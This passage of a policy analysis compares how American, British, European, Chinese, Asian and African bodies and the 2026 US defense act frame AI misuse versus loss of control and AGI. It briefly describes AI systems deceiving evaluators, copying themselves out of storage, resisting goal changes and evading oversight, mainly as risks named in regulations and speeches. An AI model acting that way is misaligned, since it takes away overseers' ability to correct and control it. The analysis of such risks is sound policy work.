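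Each of these threats begins with a person who intends to do wrong. Even the technical failures on the list, such as a chatbot giving biased answers, result from someone's interference.

The forecast of incremental change now looks too mild. During the year the assessment covered, Anthropic reported the largely automated cyberattacks described earlier, although a few striking cases do not show how most hackers work.

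The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026) reported in March that the department had issued no new edition of its threat report under the current administration. The journalist Ken Klippenstein obtained a draft of the 2026 edition. His article *Leaked Doc* describes the draft's emphasis on domestic extremism and lists many other threats, including cyberattacks, small drones and smuggling. The article doesn't mention AI, but its subject is domestic terrorism, so the omission isn't evidence that the draft leaves AI out.

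Congress has considered a narrower replacement. According to congress.wiki's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, a bill introduced in February 2025 would require the department to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year for five years. Each assessment would review the previous year's incidents, including attempts to use AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The assessments would provide a regular record of misuse, but they would not cover an AI system that escaped its operators without a terrorist's help.

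### Can the one-year window explain the silence?

The report's one-year window probably partly explains why the word is missing, but the agencies look well beyond that window on other subjects. They project missile numbers to 2035, expect armed conflict to threaten American interests through the end of the decade, and forecast Chinese, Russian and North Korean missile development over the next five years.

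The closest comparison to superintelligence is a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption. The agencies acknowledge that no country has built one and that the timing is unclear, but they still describe the consequences, including the exposure of financial, medical and government data, and name the countries spending billions to build one first. They could have written a similar paragraph about superintelligence while acknowledging that nobody knows when it will arrive.

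A better explanation than the length of the window may be that analysts know what to look for in the other cases. They can count missile programs and watch test flights. Mathematicians worked out in the 1990s how a large quantum computer could break widely used codes, and engineers already have replacement codes. People who study superintelligence still disagree about what would count as superintelligence, how fast it would arrive and whether a rival could see it coming, so an analyst who must show evidence for every judgment has much less to work with. This explanation is an inference from the three cases.

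The agencies have also lost the office that used to study such questions. The National Intelligence Council's long-range forecast of 2021, ODNI's *Global Trends 2040*, defined artificial general intelligence as a system that might one day match a human's ability to understand and learn. The web version, ODNI's *Structural Forces*, says "match or exceed", which allows for superintelligence. It also predicted that AI would improve health care, transportation and crop yields by 2040, and said that leaders hoped to use it to reshape economies and even war. American intelligence analysts therefore knew of the idea and were willing to include it in a public report with a long enough horizon.

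In August 2025 Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which produced that series. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganization accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda and asserted that a draft of its next forecast broke professional standards. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials suggested that the motive was instead the draft's treatment of climate change, which conflicted with the administration's support for fossil fuels. Gabbard also directed the intelligence agencies' research arm to work on near-term gaps instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". Whatever the motive, there are now fewer places for a discussion of superintelligence to appear. CSO Online's *ODNI to CISOs on threat assessments* (2026), written for corporate security chiefs, says the annual assessment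 has also moved away from a "global, future-leaning" approach.

Political priorities also affect the annual report more directly. Gabbard told the Senate that the 2026 edition follows the order of priorities in the President's National Security Strategy. Her first assessment, in 2025, omitted climate change for the first time in more than a decade. According to International Intrigue's *US sounds the alarm with intelligence warning*, she explained that environmental awareness is a given and the report concentrates on direct threats. The 2026 edition mentions extreme weather only as a cause of migration. Few people would conclude that the government's analysts had stopped believing in climate change, and omitting superintelligence does not necessarily mean that they dismiss it either.

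### Do the agencies think AI only magnifies old threats?

Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, considers it sensible that the assessment mentions neither superintelligence nor human extinction. He quotes three passages from it: the warning about human control, the one about AI autonomy, and a general remark that AI and quantum computing will matter for national security. He calls these the "sum total" of what the agencies say about AI's dangers. In his view, the agencies think that AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there", and they are basically right.

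Klippenstein's best argument is about incentives. He writes that technology companies gain publicity from frightening predictions, while the best-known skeptics, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, favor freely available models that strict licensing could harm. Intelligence agencies also tend to inflate threats, so he thinks the public should take note if even they do not warn of a machine uprising. He cites a RAND study of catastrophic risks and the Homeland Threat Assessment as support. He observes that nearly everything on the Department of Homeland Security's list is older than AI, because propaganda and fraud are ancient and officials have worried about terrorists with biological weapons since at least the Clinton administration.

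His list, however, omits the assessment's statements that AI has influenced targeting in war and could help design weapons, both of which are on the same page as two of his quotations. It also omits Gabbard's remark about machines acting autonomously against American interests. He adds the word "merely" when he writes that the Homeland Threat Assessment sees AI as "merely" adding complexity to existing threats.

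Two of the three passages Klippenstein quotes do not fit his summary of the agencies' view, because they are about whether humans will stay in control of machines. Propaganda existed before AI, but software that pursues a goal against its operators' wishes is hard to describe as an old threat made larger. The agencies say very little about this danger.

The intelligence community can evidently believe in a danger and still leave it out of the relevant chapter of this report. The chapter on cyberattacks doesn't mention AI, yet on the day the report was released, Gabbard told the Senate that AI would likely accelerate cyber threats. If the intelligence community makes such an omission about hacking, which is already happening, it could do the same with superintelligence.

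Invented numbers can illustrate how strongly the omission of superintelligence suggests that the agencies dismiss it. Suppose that agencies which took it seriously would still omit it from a public, one-year report 70 percent of the time, and that agencies which dismissed it would omit it 95 percent of the time. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should then put the chance that the agencies dismiss it at about 58 percent. Klippenstein's point about threat inflation makes the omission stronger evidence, because agencies fond of alarming stories would be more likely to include this one. If that lowers the 70 percent to 40, the reader's estimate should rise to about 70 percent. In both cases the omission supports his view but leaves considerable doubt, especially since the agencies offer policymakers more in classified briefings.

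Klippenstein's case is stronger on misuse alone, because the threats that the Department of Homeland Security listed are familiar. But a familiar threat can become much worse if many more people can carry it out. Klippenstein accepts that these problems deserve concern and denies only that they are "the end of the world".

### MI5 looks past present misuse

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, described the two risks separately in his annual speech on October 16, 2025. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) mainly concerned near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from other states. McCallum began his remarks on AI with its present uses. He said that terrorists used it for propaganda and to study possible targets, while states used it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025). MI5 also used it to work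 more effectively, he said.

He then turned to what he called the next frontier, "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and was generally optimistic about technology, but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. The Independent (2025) reported that British intelligence had begun work on the problem.

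McCallum added that AI might never "mean" us harm but could still cause it. This is notable coming from the head of a security service, because for this one threat he did not require an adversary's intent. However, he gave no date or probability, and a speech does not have to meet the standards of a formal assessment.

McCallum's distinction also differs from the one between generative AI and superintelligence. He separates AI that people direct from AI that acts on its own, and he does not say in the passage that the second kind must be more intelligent than a human. The self-copying server agent described earlier would count as AI that acts on its own. A superintelligence that obeyed a hostile government would count as AI that people direct, as would the AI used by hackers and propagandists. Analysts who classify his warning as one about superintelligence would therefore miss some of what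 worried him.

The speech led to a debate in Parliament in January 2026. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate distinguishes passive from active loss of control. Passive loss happens when people trust automated decisions too much or the decisions come too fast for anyone to check. A general who approved an AI's list of targets without reading it would have lost control this way. Active loss happens when an AI system undermines control, for instance by hiding what it can do. McCallum's word "evade" suggests the active kind. The American agencies' concern with "how AI is used" sounds closer to the passive kind, while Gabbard's reference to machines that violate American interests sounds like the active one.

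The briefing reported that experts agreed existing systems could not undermine human control, though some had begun to show rudimentary versions of the skills needed to do so. In December 2025 the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found that some of those skills were improving. The Library treats superintelligence as a further, hypothetical question and notes disagreement over whether it could threaten humanity's existence.

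By then the British government had also commissioned RAND to study how to prepare for an emergency. RAND's July 2025 report recommended, among other things, that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, which officials did not yet have when MI5 began to think about the threat.

### How have Britain's forecasts held up?

McCallum's account of current threats is a useful check on forecasts about generative AI that the British government made two years before his speech. *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* appeared in October 2023, shortly before the AI summit at Bletchley Park. In it, the government judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, but that it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. The government expected digital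 risks such as cybercrime to be the most likely and to have the greatest impact.

*Future Risks of Frontier AI*, a companion government paper, covers more capable systems, including the risk of losing control of them. Officials had given the two subjects separate papers, with different time horizons, well before MI5's chief distinguished between them in a speech.

McCallum's 2025 list fits the main forecast well. Terrorists were still producing propaganda and states were still interfering in elections, now with better tools. The extortion campaign that Gabbard described fits the forecast about cybercrime. But the prediction that AI would mostly amplify existing risks was fairly safe, since almost any misuse of a new technology resembles some older crime. Klippenstein makes the same claim, though the British forecast covered only the period up to 2025.

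The British government paper "Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025" judged that generative AI was unlikely to automate computer hacking fully by 2025. The attacks that Anthropic reported that year were largely but not fully automated, so the forecast was narrowly correct.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar judgment in May 2025. *Impact of AI on Cyber Threat from Now to 2027* said that AI would almost certainly make parts of a cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, but that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would still have to take part. On the British scale, "unlikely" still leaves a substantial chance of such attacks. AI agents have improved a great deal since May 2025, so an analyst in December 2026 should recheck the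 estimate before using it.

The National Risk Register, the public version of the British government's internal risk assessment, separates acute risks from chronic ones. Acute risks are distinct events, such as an attack on the electricity network, and officials score them for likelihood and impact. Chronic risks weaken a country over a longer period. The 2023 register classed AI as a chronic risk, with disinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples, and so gave it no score. The government has since moved chronic risks into a separate publication. This division works reasonably well for misuse, because a cyberattack on a power company counts as an acute risk whether or not the attackers used AI. A sudden loss of control over an AI system is harder to classify, because it would be an acute emergency arising from a risk the register had classed as chronic.

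## What do regional security bodies and other states say?

The European Union and China name loss of control as a risk of advanced AI. NATO's scientists, Southeast Asia's defense ministers and the African Union's security council do not, and none of the three uses the word "superintelligence". The difference has more to do with the purpose of each body's document than with how far ahead the body looks.

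### NATO looks twenty years ahead

In 2025, the research arm of NATO, the Western military alliance, published a forecast titled *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*. It draws on national strategies, think-tank reports and surveys of NATO's expert network. The report advises the alliance's leaders but does not represent NATO's official position.

One possible explanation for the American agencies' silence about superintelligence is that an annual report has no room for it. NATO's report helps to test this because it covers twenty years, yet it gives AGI only one sentence. It says that generative AI will transform research and that AGI, if anyone develops it, will have effects that are "even more revolutionary". It does not define AGI, say when it might arrive or connect it with any danger, and the terms "superintelligence" and "loss of control" do not appear. The report does speculate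 about other things, including brain implants for soldiers, homemade bioweapons and an internet that splits into regional networks.

The paper gives disinformation more attention than any other AI danger. It warns that generative AI lets almost anyone produce persuasive propaganda cheaply, and cites analysts who found that software had generated a significant portion of the posts about NATO on Russian-language social media. It also warns that AI tools trained on biological data could help someone design pathogens that resist existing treatments, and that attackers could plant false data in the models that hospitals or banks use.

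The paper warns that commanders who rely too heavily on AI could escalate a battle without meaning to. This comes close to loss of control, and in the House of Lords Library's terms it would be passive loss of control. The paper also notes that allied militaries require a human "in the loop" for decisions.

Elsewhere the paper says that chatbots "are able to trick existing safeguards" and produce dangerous information. This probably means that users found ways around the safeguards, which is misuse. Taken literally, it means that the chatbots outwit their makers, which would be an early form of active loss of control. Loose wording like this can easily move an incident from one category to the other.

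NATO's *Science and Technology Trends 2025–2045* mostly treats AI as a race that like-minded countries must pool their expertise to win. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* objects that the report presents innovation as an outside force acting on politics, when political and cultural institutions also shape innovation. Seeing technology as something that simply arrives may help explain why the report focuses on keeping up with it and gives less thought to whether people can control what they adopt. NATO's leaders also receive a second, classified volume, so the public one doesn't show everything they have read.

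### The European Union treats loss of control as a risk of current models

Of the European Union's 27 member states, 23 also belong to NATO, yet the EU's main document on advanced AI has a quite different list of dangers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI published in July 2025, specifies four risks that companies must look for:

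- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Three of the four risks mainly concern what people might do with a model. The chapter gives equal weight to the fourth, loss of control, and lists ways it might come about, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and AI that creates or improves other AI. The glossary that the European Commission (2025) published with the chapter goes further by including AI models in its definition of "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. It gives the example of a model that copies itself out of secure storage.

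The code applies to models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act ties to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model does not have to be superintelligent to qualify. The independent experts who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples, all of which were on the market in 2025. Companies therefore had to consider loss of control for products that customers were already using.

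The definition is relative, so it changes as the technology advances and would cover a generative model that reached superintelligence. But the Act also sets a fixed threshold, presuming systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. The experts had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules, and warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years.

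Under the code, companies assess each model throughout its life cycle, from development until after its release, rather than over a fixed period. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Suppose a company's best model can help a trained hacker work faster, and the next tier begins when a model can run a whole attack alone. The company would have to give a date range or a set of probabilities for reaching that tier, and explain its assumptions. Developers therefore must make the kind of forecast that the American agencies leave out of their public report. They know their own plans best, but they also have a commercial interest in what they forecast.

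It is less clear who in government would check these forecasts. The experts complained that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules, to follow the frontier of AI and work out what it meant for the office. They recommended creating a foresight unit.

The code requires companies to look for loss of control but does not estimate how likely it is. It invokes the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act before the evidence is complete. The code is therefore not proof that the EU expects loss of control to happen.

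### China adds loss of control to its framework

China's most influential AI standards committee released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, a year after the first. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe it as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. The Communist Party's focus on AI-generated content has not weakened.

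According to China Daily (2025), the most significant change is a new principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" from only preventing risks to ensuring that technology stays under human control. In a commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, Wang wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The public American assessment of 2026 includes no AI danger on that scale. The commentary is one researcher's view, not policy, but the regulator would hardly publish an interpretation it considered badly wrong.

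The regulator's announcement is milder. In the version in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, officials say they want AI to be "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" and hope for more international cooperation. "Controllable" could mean that engineers can stop the system or that the state can decide what it outputs. Wang's commentary supports the first meaning, the party's concern with content supports the second, and a Chinese official could easily intend both.

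The new principle refers to a failure of control and does not specify a level of intelligence, so a search of Chinese policy documents for *chaoji zhineng*, a common translation of "superintelligence", would miss it.

Chinese officials also address generative AI in a separate document. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the same committee, has set basic safety requirements for generative AI services since November 1, 2025. The framework also covers present dangers, since people can already abuse open-source models, so the two documents do not simply divide present AI from future AI. As in the EU, the framework's timeline follows the life cycle of a system. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the framework gives technical recommendations for each stage.

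### Southeast Asian ministers worry about miscalculation

The defense ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a three-page statement on military AI in Penang, Malaysia, on February 26, 2025. They name an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict as risks, but give no timeframe for them. ASEAN (2025) does not mention superintelligence, AGI, loss of control or generative AI, so it does not address the distinction Western analysts draw between superintelligence and present-day systems.

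Miscalculation is hard to place on either side of that distinction. If a navy's software mistakes a fishing fleet for a hostile formation and the commander opens fire, nobody has misused the software or lost control of it, and it need not be very intelligent. A threat assessment divided only into misuse and loss of control would have no category for the incident.

Researchers in the region share the ministers' practical outlook. In a report from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), ASEAN defense institutes raise concerns about unclear accountability, bias, over-reliance, vulnerability to cyberattack and the gaps between richer and poorer members. In *AI in Defence*, Muhammad Faizal (2025) urged the region's militaries to plan their next steps before the ministers met again that November. Malaysia's defense minister said in October that the coming meetings would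 adopt a joint statement on military AI, which he described as a commitment "to approach AI responsibly" (The Star, *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement*, 2025).

Singapore's institutes also look at particular countries and technologies. Participants at an RSIS workshop in February 2026 discussed how AI affects China's security strategy and the rest of Asia (summarized in Seow, 2026). A guest column in the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *Counterpoint Indo-Pacific #2* (2026) discusses frontier models, the most capable AI of the day, as both a help and a threat in cybersecurity. Its analysis doesn't depend on whether these models are close to superintelligence.

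### Missiles and scams across the Asia-Pacific

The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) brings together scholars and officials who speak in a private capacity. Two of the six papers in its 2026 outlook deal with AI, and they describe very different dangers.

Umi Ariga of the Japan Institute of International Affairs writes about Northeast Asia, where a missile can reach its target in minutes. In her example, sensors detect a launch over the Korean Peninsula, and the warning passes through automated processing, data links and command networks before it reaches a person. Each stage saves time but also gives an attacker another place to interfere. If someone breaks into a satellite ground station, commanders may not be able to tell a technical fault from the start of an attack, and may act before they know. A cyber incident could then lead to fighting at sea or in the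 air.

Ariga does not think these technologies overturn deterrence, and she points out that military AI often performs better in demonstrations than in battle. But she argues that stability in a crisis depends as much on "perceived trajectories" as on finished systems. Sarah Kreps makes much the same argument about the period before AGI.

Ariga, like the American intelligence agencies, discusses quantum computing as a longer-term issue. She writes that governments have to assume an enemy could one day read the messages it intercepts now.

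The outlook's second AI paper, by Mark Bryan Manantan of La Trobe University, is about online fraud in Southeast Asia. According to the summary in CSCAP (2026), he argues that generative AI lets criminals run larger and more convincing scams, but also gives governments and companies new ways to detect them.

### The African Union asks who owns the technology

Foreign ministers and other representatives on the African Union's Peace and Security Council discussed AI on April 16, 2026. The council's *Communiqué* (2026) names disinformation, cybercrime, privacy violations, violence aided by technology, the exploitation of Africa's data and the use of AI as a weapon. It does not mention superintelligence, AGI, loss of control or generative AI. The council gives no time frame, but it asks for regular reports that include emerging risks.

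Ethiopia's foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, who chaired the meeting, partly explained the emphasis by saying that AI was no longer a distant innovation and was already reshaping institutions (ENA, *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace*, 2026). African governments had not always focused on AI's dangers. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) write that people across the continent first greeted AI with enthusiasm, and they describe the council's later thinking as more sober.

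The council is at least as concerned about who owns AI as about its misuse. It wants Africa to control its own AI "in the entire AI ecosystem", and calls for local data storage, access to source code, systems in African languages and a fund for African companies. It also lists what the continent lacks, including electricity, computing power, good data and trained people.

The council also wants to use AI in threat assessment, and has asked the African Union Commission to gradually add AI tools to the Continental Early Warning System, which monitors signs of conflict. The tools would help with tasks such as mapping risks and building scenarios. If they run on foreign models, the Union's conflict warnings will depend on foreign technology, which it is trying to rely on less.

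### "Human control" can mean two things

The word "control" appears in almost all of these documents, but they may not all express the same fear. The African Union council wants "meaningful human control", and the ASEAN ministers want safeguards for human judgment and control over the use of force. The ministers add that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines".

These phrases come from the debate about autonomous weapons. They mean that a person should decide whether to attack and should answer for the result. The EU's code instead concerns the ability to direct, change or shut down a model.

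Either kind of control can fail while the other holds. A drone might follow its programming and return when ordered, yet choose its own targets because its operators told it to. They can stop it at any time, but nobody exercises judgment over each attack. The self-copying server agent described earlier escapes its operators' control, but no weapon is involved. An analyst who counted the ASEAN statement as a warning about uncontrollable AI would be misreading it, because it sets a rule for soldiers and does not predict how machines will behave.

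### Why do they differ?

One explanation is that countries that build frontier AI worry about losing control of it. China fits this well, since NATO describes it and the United States as the two leading players in AI. The EU fits poorly, because all three models its experts gave as examples are American. NATO fits worst, because it includes the United States but its forecast doesn't mention loss of control.

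Dependence on foreign technology explains more of what regional bodies include. It is the obvious reason the African Union makes demands about data and source code, and probably why ASEAN wants more technology sharing. NATO has a similar worry about private companies, which now drive most defense innovation. But dependence does not explain why anyone would leave out loss of control. A country that runs its hospitals on a foreign model would suffer if the model's makers lost control of it, and could do little to stop it. The EU also relies on foreign models, and it included loss of control in its list.

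Another possible explanation is that these bodies are too busy with immediate dangers to consider distant ones. Superintelligence may well seem remote to Southeast Asian police facing industrial-scale fraud, or to African governments facing disinformation in the middle of a war. This explanation is plausible for the African Union, whose chair stressed that AI is already at work. It cannot explain NATO's forecast, which covers even solar geoengineering. Urgent concerns also don't always displace others, since Chinese experts added loss of control while the party kept its older concern with content.

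Each document's purpose and audience explain the six cases better. The EU and China wrote for the people who develop and run AI systems, and can regulate them. A developer can test whether a model deceives its evaluators, so it makes sense to name that danger. NATO, ASEAN and the African Union council wrote for ministers and military leaders, who mostly buy AI or face enemies who use it. These readers can't retrain a model, but they can decide who may order an attack. NATO and the EU support this explanation, because they have largely the same member governments but produced very different lists.

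This explanation is incomplete. MI5 is a security service, yet its head spoke about AI that might evade human control, though Britain also has a government institute that tests frontier models. Whether a discussion covers superintelligence also depends partly on the question its organizers ask. The Canadian workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* considered it because the workshop's subject was the full range of AI futures.

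Diplomacy probably shortens the list further. ASEAN decides by consensus, so its ministers publish only what every member accepts. They also borrowed much of their language from United Nations texts on military AI. CSCAP's *Strategic Alignment or Sovereign AI?* (2025) notes that the international AI summits formally dropped the term "AI safety" at the Paris meeting in February 2025. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement there, but China signed it. A regional body may avoid a contested phrase to prevent an argument among its members, whatever its experts believe about the risk.

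| Document | Risks named | Terms used | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO forecast | Disinformation, biological weapons, tampering with models, over-reliance on AI | Generative AI; AGI once; neither superintelligence nor loss of control | 2025 to 2045 |
| European Commission code | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Loss of control, with a definition; systemic risk | Each model's life cycle, plus companies' own forecasts |
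| China's Framework 2.0, as described by Sheehan and Singer, China Daily and SESEC | Harmful content, abuse of open-source models, loss of control | Loss of control | Each system's life cycle |
| ASEAN ministers' statement | Arms race, miscalculation, overdependence, lower threshold for conflict | Human control over force; none of generative AI, AGI, superintelligence or loss of control | None given |
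| CSCAP outlook | Faster military escalation, interference with data, scams | Generative AI; quantum computing as the longer-term worry | 2026 edition, with some longer-term concerns |
| African Union Peace and Security Council communiqué | Disinformation, cybercrime, exploitation of data, AI as a weapon | Meaningful human control; none of generative AI, AGI, superintelligence or loss of control | None given; regular reports requested |

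## How do laws and government bodies divide the two risks?

Congress has assigned work on current and future AI to separate bodies in the Pentagon. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team to assess the models that the armed forces already use and a committee to study artificial general intelligence. By contrast, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use one term, "super intelligence", for all AI. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force, which has so far dealt mostly with current AI.

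### One defense act, two bodies

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, so lawmakers use it for measures that might never pass alone. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act, which became law in December 2025. Most concern AI that already exists. Section 1512, for example, requires a policy on dangers such as tampering with training data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1535 is the only provision on future AI that Kraus (2026) describes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

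U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets the rules for current models. The Secretary of Defense must form a team under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The team writes a standard framework for assessing the models in use, with performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and checks against ethical principles, as well as guidelines for models the department may buy later. The department must then apply the framework to every "major" AI system.

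A system is major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or office functions, and it is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Systems still in research or testing don't count. None of these conditions concerns how capable the model is, so a mediocre personnel assistant with 600 users could qualify when a brilliant war-planning model with 40 could not. Basumallik and colleagues object that the excluded systems may be the Pentagon's most advanced AI work, where the stakes are highest and monitoring is hardest.

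The futures committee comes from U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve AGI. It must also forecast how AI agents, brain-inspired computing and other technologies might lead to AGI, judge whether adversaries are pursuing it, and propose defenses. Its forecasts must cover "multiple time horizons", while the American intelligence agencies' annual report is limited to one year. The committee also takes over, at least for the military, some of the long-range thinking that those agencies lost when they closed their Strategic Futures Group.

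| | Section 1533 team | Section 1535 committee |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that the Pentagon uses or may buy | AI beyond today's, AGI, and adversaries' AI |
| Head | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Deputy Secretary of Defense and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Deadline to set it up | June 1, 2026 | April 1, 2026 |
| Main product | Framework by June 1, 2027; assessments of major systems by January 1, 2028 | Report to Congress by January 31, 2027 |
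| End date | December 31, 2030 | December 31, 2027 |

Oddly, the committee that studies future AI is due to close three years before the team that studies current models. It must also report on AGI four months before the team has to finish its method for testing current models.

Congress divided the work between the two bodies by how advanced the AI is and whether the Pentagon already has it, not by misuse and loss of control. The futures committee must both propose guardrails against misuse and assess whether humans will be able to override advanced AI. The Section 1533 team deals only with the Pentagon's own models, so only the futures committee looks at adversaries. An enemy's use of current AI, the threat most analysts write about, does not fit neatly into either body's work.

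Autonomous weapons have separate rules. A Pentagon directive requires designs that let commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. This can include a person deciding to launch a weapon that then operates alone. Under Section 1061 of the act, the department must tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive's review process. American law therefore treats human judgment over the use of force separately from the ability to override an advanced AI system, while international statements often use the same phrase for both.

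### The missing definition of AGI

Section 1535 defines "innovation ecosystem" but not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it mentions four times. The committee first appeared in U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025. That bill described AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and distinguished them from narrow systems built for specific jobs. Because the definition has no upper limit, it includes superintelligence, as RAND's definition does. Kraus found the same wording in an earlier version of the defense act, so the definition seems to have been dropped late in the process.

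Congress also broadened the committee's job. Rounds wanted an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" that would track adversaries' progress toward AGI and develop "counter-artificial general intelligence strategies". The enacted committee looks at adversaries' use of AI in general, including AGI, and develops "counter-artificial intelligence" strategies. Congress dropped Rounds's suggestion that the committee consider loans and purchase commitments to pay for AGI, and added the duties on human override. The final version is probably more useful to a commander, but the committee could now meet its obligations with a report mostly about the next generation of ordinary models.

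Descriptions of the committee already differ on whether they mention AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* puts it in the headline. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the lawmakers who passed the act, describes Section 1535 in one sentence about "advanced AI strategy" and doesn't mention AGI.

The word "superintelligence" appears in neither section, but the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines "artificial superintelligence".

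### Would a model of late 2026 qualify?

Suppose a Pentagon lawyer had to decide in December 2026 whether one of the leading models falls under each of these texts.

A lawyer would have trouble arguing that a leading model falls outside the definition in S. 2604. The leading models already beat specialists in some fields, though their performance is uneven enough that the lawyer might reasonably deny that they match people across most cognitive work. But the bill requires only the "potential" to do so, and does not specify how to measure it.

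The meaning of the enacted phrase "more advanced than any existing" AI depends on the date used for comparison. If Congress meant systems more advanced than those of December 2025, when the act became law, the best models of late 2026 qualify. If it meant more advanced than whatever exists when the committee meets, no finished model can qualify, because it would already exist. The second reading suits a committee that plans ahead, but under it the committee would lose responsibility for AGI once AGI was built, except for studying how adversaries might use it, a task the act assigns separately.

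| Text | Test | Does a leading model of December 2026 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2604, "artificial general intelligence" | Potential to match or exceed humans across most cognitive tasks | Arguably yes |
| Section 1535, advanced systems | More advanced than any existing system | Yes, if compared with December 2025; no, if compared with today |
| Section 1535, AGI | None given | The committee has to decide |
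| Section 1533, "major" system | Number of users, purpose and possible harm | Yes, if enough people in the Pentagon rely on it |
| IBM's description of AGI, which DefenseScoop quotes | Matches or exceeds humans "across any task" | No |
| Trump's order, "super intelligence" | Agencies previously called it AI | Yes, as do far weaker systems |

DefenseScoop used IBM's definition of AGI because the law doesn't contain one. IBM's definition is much stricter than the one Congress removed, so readers of that article would think AGI is further away than Rounds's bill implied. Leaving out the definition lets senior officers prepare for very capable AI without first arguing about whether it is AGI. But if they write in their report that AGI is unlikely before 2030, Congress won't know what they think is unlikely unless they define AGI themselves.

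### Has the committee met?

Basumallik and colleagues found no public material as of June 30, 2026, showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline or whether the committee had met. They don't treat this as alarming, because the act doesn't require the department to announce either. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a briefing on the committee within 60 days.

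The committee must meet at least once every three months, so it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. It has no staff or budget of its own, and its members already run large parts of the armed forces. Basumallik and colleagues expect that the members may delegate the work to subordinates with less authority, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and put off the harder disagreements. But they also point out that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. The committee will continue for eleven months after January 2027, with no further reports due. Its work in that time will depend largely on whether members of Congress keep asking about it.

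The act requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the report. That would give outsiders an official public account of how the country's defense leaders think about AGI, which the American intelligence agencies have not provided.

The Section 1533 team's framework is not due until June 2027, but a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how anyone would coordinate the two efforts. Kraus doubts that the framework will be as cautious in practice as the act sounds, because the Pentagon's AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

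### The Super Intelligence Force

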